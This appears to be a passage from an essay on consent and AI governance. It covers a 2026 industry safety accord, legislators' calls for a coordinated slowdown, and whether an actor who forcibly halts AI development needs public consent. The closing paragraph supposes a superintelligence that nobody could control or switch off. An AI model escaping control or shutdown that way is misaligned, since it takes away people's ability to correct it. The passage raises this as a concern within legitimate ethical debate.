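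One response has been for the companies to restrain themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The companies expressly consented to the accord, but the public isn't a party to it.

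Earlier that month, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and noted that the man proposing a slowdown was leading the race. Even some legislators have looked to the companies. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to pace development together, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). A slowdown that the companies arranged among themselves might be sensible and popular, but the public would have had no say in it. Voters could at least remove legislators who imposed one.

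Developers and an actor who halts their work may not need consent equally, because consent matters only where someone has a right they could waive. People plausibly have a right not to be exposed by others to a serious risk of death, and it is doubtful that anyone has a right to build a system that imposes such a risk. If so, developers need the public's consent more than someone who stops them needs theirs. But Critch points out that forcible shutdowns would involve violating other people's property and other countries' borders, and a worldwide halt might also end research that threatened nobody. The actor would still need to ask for consent to these things, even if the developers had never asked for the public's. The actor may be right to stop a reckless project, but that would not mean the public had agreed to let it keep control afterwards.

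An AI developer that built a superintelligence nobody could control or switch off would present humanity with a fait accompli at least as final as the secret halt. People's silence the next day would be no better evidence of consent than their silence after the halt.
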